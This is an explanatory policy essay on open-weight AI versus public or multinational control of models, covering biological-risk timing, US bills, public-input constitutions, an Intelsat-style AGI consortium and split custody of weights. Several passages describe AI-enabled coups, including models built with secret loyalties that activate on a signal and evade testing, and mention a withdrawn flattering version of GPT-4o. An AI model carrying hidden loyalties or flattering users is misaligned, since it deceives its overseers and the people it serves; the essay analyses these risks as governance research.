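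He names the best objection himself. Biological attacks are rare, and AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts one in the interval. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times takes nine doublings. If attempts are independent and happen at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of at least one in an interval of $T$ years is $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$. Some invented rates give these chances of a warning:

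| Time for each doubling | Length of the interval | One attempt every 5 years | One a year | Three a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 14% | 53% | 89% |
| 2 months | 18 months | 26% | 78% | 99% |
| 4 months | 3 years | 45% | 95% | over 99% |

Alexander expects AI to make attempts both more frequent and deadlier, which would move the world towards the right of the table. Even if he is wrong about that, he thinks hacking would be enough to get people's attention.

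One weakness in his argument, which the table doesn't show, is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but not the use of models people had already downloaded. If effectiveness doubles every four months and governments need a year to pass and enforce a ban, the best model in circulation by then could be eight times as helpful to attackers as the one used in the first attack. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if that attack comes while the published models are still too weak to enable intolerable harm. Chinese companies would also have to stop publishing, and an attack in the US might not persuade them.

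### Owning an AI or renting one

Alexander is willing to take this risk mainly because open weights could help people stay independent. He writes that they are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic use a model temporarily and under the company's rules, which he finds increasingly like a nanny state's. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" (farmers who owned their land) or as "corporate serfs". In 2015 he mostly dismissed the danger of concentrated power, but he now says the other ways to stay independent are "fewer and harder".

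Owning a model protects people from its developer, who can't read their conversations, change the model's values overnight or close their account. This matters most to people a company or government might want to cut off, such as journalists or members of an opposition party.

A yeoman could live off his land, but a model produces nothing without a computer to run it. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware that most people have to rent time on someone else's machines. They are still better off than customers of a closed model, because they can take the same model to another host if the first one treats them badly. But the host can see their data and might secretly run an altered version of the model. People can avoid both risks by running a small model on their own computer, though small models are much less capable.

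Sharing the weights also doesn't give people equal amounts of AI. Suppose a company and a family have the same model, but the company has enough computers to run 100,000 copies and the family can run only one. If AI can do most jobs, the company has a workforce of 100,000 and the family has one assistant. The letter asks for more compute for start-ups and researchers, not for the general public. People who lost their wages to AI would need a claim on the proceeds that open weights don't provide, such as a share of the profits or a public supply of computing.

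The most serious danger of concentrated power is that somebody uses it to take over a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why advanced AI could make this easier. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Somebody inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

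Open weights help most against exclusive access to powerful AI, because they give everyone else models to resist with. But they help only if the published models are close to the best ones, and a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI starts to improve much faster.

Open weights let outsiders test a model for secret loyalties as much as they like, but the tests could still miss a loyalty that appears only after a particular signal. Access to the training data and records would help more. Open weights also do nothing to stop a leader from replacing soldiers with obedient machines, and could even make it easier, because the leader could retrain a published model without asking a company that might refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the strongest systems among several independent parties, which doesn't require giving them to everyone.

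Keeping chips from China, as Amodei proposes, would make it less likely that an authoritarian government will have the strongest AI, but it would concentrate control of the most advanced AI in a few American companies and the government that regulates them. The signers' warning about leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" applies to that outcome. Their remedy would work better if those providers published their best models, but most of the ones that signed do not.

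### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, neither of the two bills most relevant to open weights had become law. One of them, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would promote American open models. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to using American models and work with start-ups to remove them. The department would also publish an assessment of the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including censorship, data security and help with biological or nuclear weapons.

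Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls this a double standard because the bill promotes American open models and publicises the dangers of foreign ones. The newspaper has its own reasons to object, but it has a point about misuse. The bill's sponsor describes it as requiring a risk assessment only for foreign models, but a model that helps somebody make a weapon is equally dangerous wherever its developer is based.

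The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, deals with catastrophic risk. It covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, every such developer would have to publish information about its models and report incidents, whatever its revenue. Developers with more revenue and spending would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The largest, roughly five companies, would have to hire an outside organisation for continuing assessments. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation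 In The New Congress* (2026).

The compute threshold would probably exempt most open-weight models. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 is a seventeenth of the threshold, and Apertus used a sixteenth. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used to train K3. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so by the $6ND$ formula it would exceed the threshold only if it was trained on more than about 160 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as Apertus. (This leaves out any compute used for reinforcement learning.) Some supporters of open weights oppose the bill anyway, because a regulator might change the thresholds. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) mentions a power to raise them, which would exempt more developers. The more serious danger seems to be that the thresholds will cover too few models, since better methods let developers reach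 any given level of hacking ability with less compute. If a developer had already published its weights, an emergency order could stop further work on the model but could not recall the copies.

A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has the same limit. It would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, which thezvi says is obviously impossible for open-weight models, but the bill leaves those models out. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

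The FRONTIER Act has made slow progress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the whole House in December. The original bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep their own stricter laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

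Supporters of any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and some Republicans may vote with them. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

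## Collective control without publishing the weights

The FRONTIER Act would regulate the companies that train the strongest models, but it would not give the public a say in how those models behave or a share in owning them. The two main ideas for doing this while keeping the weights private are for a company to let the public help write its model's rules, or for several governments to jointly own the project that builds the model.

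Rules set by the public are easier to enforce when a model's weights are private. If people vote on how an open-weight model should behave, anyone who dislikes the result can retrain their own copy. A company that runs every copy can apply the result to all its users, though it can also choose not to.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method that relies on a written set of principles, the constitution. A grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The principles are in ordinary language, so people who know nothing about training can propose and debate them.

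In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, tried letting the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They screened out people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced many confused statements.

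Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote 30 times before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, leaving 275 statements. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same experiment, mentions a rejected proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. So participants could influence how the model answered, but not who could use it or what else the company built.

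Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. A statement's score was its support in one group multiplied by its support in the other:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2}, s).$$

Suppose group 1 has 65% of the participants, and 95% of its members support a statement that only 40% of group 2 supports. The statement would win a simple vote with 76%, but its score is 0.38. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they weren't sure training would work with a much longer list. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

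*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, calls the process a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a large group with distinct views can block a statement. But a small minority that doesn't form its own group has no such protection. If 5% of each group opposed a statement and everyone else supported it, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily, even if it mostly affected the people who opposed it.

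The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither won support from both groups. The constitution therefore included little about some of the questions on which people disagreed most. The organisers also didn't ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict.

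### How the resulting model differed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories. When a researcher asked whether the moon landing was fake, this model explained the scientific evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100, based on its 22-point lead on the Elo scale, a rating system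 from chess. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

This is decent evidence that the public can rewrite a model's principles without making the model much worse, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether it followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle. Anthropic also used the same practice prompts for both models, which it now thinks was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

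Participants also voted without the detailed discussion that Goertzel and Pitt had wanted. Huang and colleagues agree that participants might have reached more considered principles if they had talked to one another.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI funded outside experiments in public input, then formed a Collective Alignment team to build the results into its products, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All the respondents could read English, and roughly a third lived in the US.

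OpenAI asked people to judge answers, whereas Anthropic had asked them for principles. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

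The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model might agree with people for reasons that have little to do with the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts. If the figure comes from comparing answers two at a time, random guessing would agree with people half the time.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, partly with the help of AI. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI was less willing to change the rules with the most authority over the model. It didn't check with participants that the proposals reflected what they meant.

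OpenAI had a sensible reason for not simply adopting what people preferred. Participants judged each prompt in isolation, and someone may prefer an answer that helps write a persuasive political message without thinking about what happens when a campaign sends out a million of them. But the same reason supports explaining the problem to participants and asking them again, which would leave the decision with them.

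### What binds the companies

Neither company had to accept the result. When Anthropic published its experiment, Claude was still using a constitution put together by Anthropic's employees. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company replaced its original list of principles with a longer document that explains what Claude is and how it should behave. Anthropic says this document is for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so even a constitution with public approval might not cover every model. Anthropic gave up its copyright in the text, so anyone may fork it, but they can't train their version into Claude.

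OpenAI's procedure is similar. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that people from many departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote. Along with this explanation, OpenAI released tests that make it easier to notice when its models don't follow the Spec.

In a policy memo about its experiment, Anthropic (2023) claimed that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The claim about accountability is the weakest. If a company publishes what people asked for, outsiders can see where it ignored them. This may embarrass the company into changing course, but nobody can force it to. Users of a closed model can't fork it the way Linux users can fork Linux, so they can only complain or switch to another company.

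A law or a binding contract could change this, for instance by requiring a company to adopt any proposal that passes an agreed threshold. Without one, the company can drop public consultation, so Bostrom's objection to reversible promises of openness applies here too. Huang and colleagues warn that their work could distract people from company decisions it doesn't cover.

### CERN and Intelsat

Governments that own an AI project can direct it themselves instead of having to persuade a company. Proposals for a publicly owned AI laboratory often take CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. A "CERN for AI" would let several governments pool their money for a laboratory with far more compute than a university can afford.

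CERN publishes its research. If a CERN for AI also published its models, it could relieve the shortage of compute that held back BLOOM, but it would be no better able than a company to recall a dangerous model. If it kept dangerous models private, outsiders would lose the right to copy them, though the member states would still have an equal say.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, suggests a different model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The paper argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, so a commercial project is a useful precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964, and five years later it covered every inhabited continent. Members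 put in capital and paid to use the satellites, and they received a return on their investment and free access to the technical information.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AI in some detail.

| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | Forethought's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly European states | The US and its allies at first | The US and eight allies as founders; others may buy in |
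| Funding | By national income | Investment and charges for use | Investment |
| Votes | One per state | By expected use; US 60.1% | By investment; US 52% |
| Who does the technical work | Staff and visiting scientists | Companies under contract | Companies under contract |
| What happens to the results | Published | Shared among members | Weights kept secret unless members vote to release them |

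The eight other founders would be the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first four already share intelligence with the US, and the rest are important to the supply of advanced chips. Members would agree not to train a model with more than $10^{27}$ operations without the project's permission. That limit is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, so a smaller public project such as Apertus could continue.

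### Who can block a decision

When votes are allocated by investment, the rules for counting them matter as much as each member's share. In a consortium of ten members, for example, A might have invested 60% of the money, B 12%, C 8%, D 5% and six small members 2.5% each.

Intelsat capped its largest member's votes in a later agreement, which took effect in 1973. According to the treaty text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, no governor (a member's representative on the board) could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared the excess equally. In the example, A loses 20 percentage points and each of the others gains 2.2, which gives B 14.2%, C 10.2%, D 7.2% and each small member 4.7%.

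On important questions, Intelsat decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, however few votes those supporters had.

| Rule | What A needs to pass a decision | What A needs to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, no cap | Nobody else | Nobody else |
| Simple majority, 40% cap | B, C or a few smaller members | B, C or a few smaller members |
| Two-thirds, no cap | B, C or a few smaller members | Nobody else |
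| Two-thirds, 40% cap | At least three others | Nobody else |
| Two-thirds with 40% cap, or all but three members | At least three others | At least three others |

(The table leaves out a further condition, that at least four governors had to be part of any two-thirds majority.)

The cap makes it harder for A to get its way. Under the two-thirds rule, seven of the other nine members have to unite to stop A if there is no cap, but four are enough with it. A still keeps its own veto, because the others have only 60% of the votes between them, which is short of two-thirds. The cap would have to be a third or lower to remove that veto. Intelsat's alternative route does remove it, because seven members can outvote A and two allies.

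Forethought's proposal has no cap, so the US could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what goes into the AI's rules, deploying a model and releasing its weights. The US could block any of them but would need at least five other founders to pass one. The *Forethought series* explains that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions makes the plan more acceptable to the US and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

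The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the condition about founders, and this omission could give the US a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies may buy shares, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23% that is for sale and only the remaining shares counted, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%.

### Custody of the weights

Voting rights mean little if one member can take the model. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that six of the nine have to cooperate to decrypt them. It proposes this only if it is technically feasible, and doesn't explain how it would work.

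Cryptographers have a standard method for sharing a key in this way. They hide the key $k$ in a formula with five other, random numbers:

$$f(x) = k + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5.$$

Each founder receives the value of $f$ at a different point. Any six values are enough to work out the formula and therefore $k = f(0)$. With the right kind of arithmetic, five values reveal nothing about the key.

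This protects the weights in storage. But computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls those computers may be able to copy them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US. Forethought wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the US tries to take over. But if each leader could use the switches alone, any of nine governments could stop the project or threaten to. If several had to agree, they might act too late.

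Under split custody, four dissatisfied founding countries can together refuse to unlock the weights, which stops the others from using them. But none of them can fork the model by leaving with a working copy and developing it in another direction.

### Sharing the costs and benefits

Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The US would pay $520 billion of that, and the other eight founders would pay $150 billion combined.

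A tenth of the shares would go to all countries "in good standing", including non-members that don't train frontier models of their own. Half of that would be split equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year and every country qualified, their tenth would be $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world. The US share would be about $1,500 per American. The formula makes this a firmer promise than OpenAI's in 2015, but the money would do little to replace the wages of people who lost their jobs to AI.

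Countries in good standing would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with members.

### Studying a model without owning it

Structured access lets outsiders use or study a model under conditions while its weights stay with the owner, which could be a company or a group of governments. The simplest form is an ordinary online service. An owner can also give approved researchers a version that doesn't refuse requests, show them the model's internal processing, or let them fine-tune a copy that stays on the owner's machines. For very sensitive material, outsiders can work on the owner's premises, as METR did at Anthropic.

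This keeps some of the outside scrutiny that Raymond valued. Researchers with good access can investigate the cause of a fault as well as its symptoms. The owner can then correct the model for everybody, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The owner can also stop a researcher who turns out to be dangerous. But outsiders can only recommend a correction. If the owner refuses, they have no copy of the model to fork, repair and offer to other users.

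The owner also chooses who gets access and what they may publish. Stenberg never got the access to Mythos Preview he was promised, and METR had to publish its report with Anthropic's redactions. Smith and colleagues argue that restricting access to closed models strengthens the few companies that already dominate AI. An independent body could reduce the problem by deciding which researchers qualify and protecting their right to publish. The researchers would still be working on somebody else's machines, but the owner could no longer admit only friendly critics.

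### Capture and exclusion

With a single joint project, anyone who wanted to use AI to seize power would have only one organisation to capture. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends instead that several independent parties have the strongest systems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. These measures would help against a rogue manager or a small conspiracy, but less against the project's leaders, who might be able to dismiss the auditors.

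Forethought argues that countries in a coalition will insist on safeguards because each fears the others. It also wants the members to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. These protections are probably better than those of a project run only by the US government. The advantage over well-regulated private companies is less clear, and Forethought says concentrated power is one of its main hesitations. A monopoly could take its time over safety, as Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. But it would also have less reason to correct its mistakes, because users couldn't leave for a competitor.

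The project would also need an actual monopoly. The nine founding countries have fewer than a tenth of the world's people, and Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the rest. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the US would refuse to accept China in that role. It also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, although Taiwan makes chips that the project would need.

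Leaving the Soviet Union out of Intelsat did little harm, because the rival Soviet system stayed small. China is a much stronger competitor in AI, and if it stayed out, the project might have little time for safety. Forethought prefers a small group because it can agree quickly. In 1962 the US passed the law that led to Intelsat, and the founders signed the first agreement only two years later. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but a Security Council veto could paralyse it.

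Intelsat's founders also accepted unequal terms because those terms were temporary, and the US did lose influence in the 1973 agreement. Forethought similarly proposes that members renegotiate within five years of creating AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. Temporary terms worked for satellites partly because everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink. AGI might increase that lead instead, and the US would then have less reason to give up votes. Shared custody of the weights would matter most then, because it would give the other founders something to bargain with.

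### Backing by late 2026

Anthropic tried taking public input on model rules once, and OpenAI still listed it in 2026 among the ways it gathers feedback, but neither company had given the public a binding vote.

The European Commission used the phrase "CERN for AI" in February 2025 when it announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training models. These would give European companies and researchers more compute, but that is a much smaller step than governments jointly building and controlling AGI.

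Forethought's plan was further from adoption. Its author said he didn't intend to pursue it. He published it in January, as work in progress, in case some event suddenly made governments want an international project. The main bills in the US Congress would leave frontier AI in private hands.

Structured access had the most support in practice, since companies were already letting METR and government institutes examine their models or internal records. The FRONTIER Act would require some outside assessments if Congress passed it.
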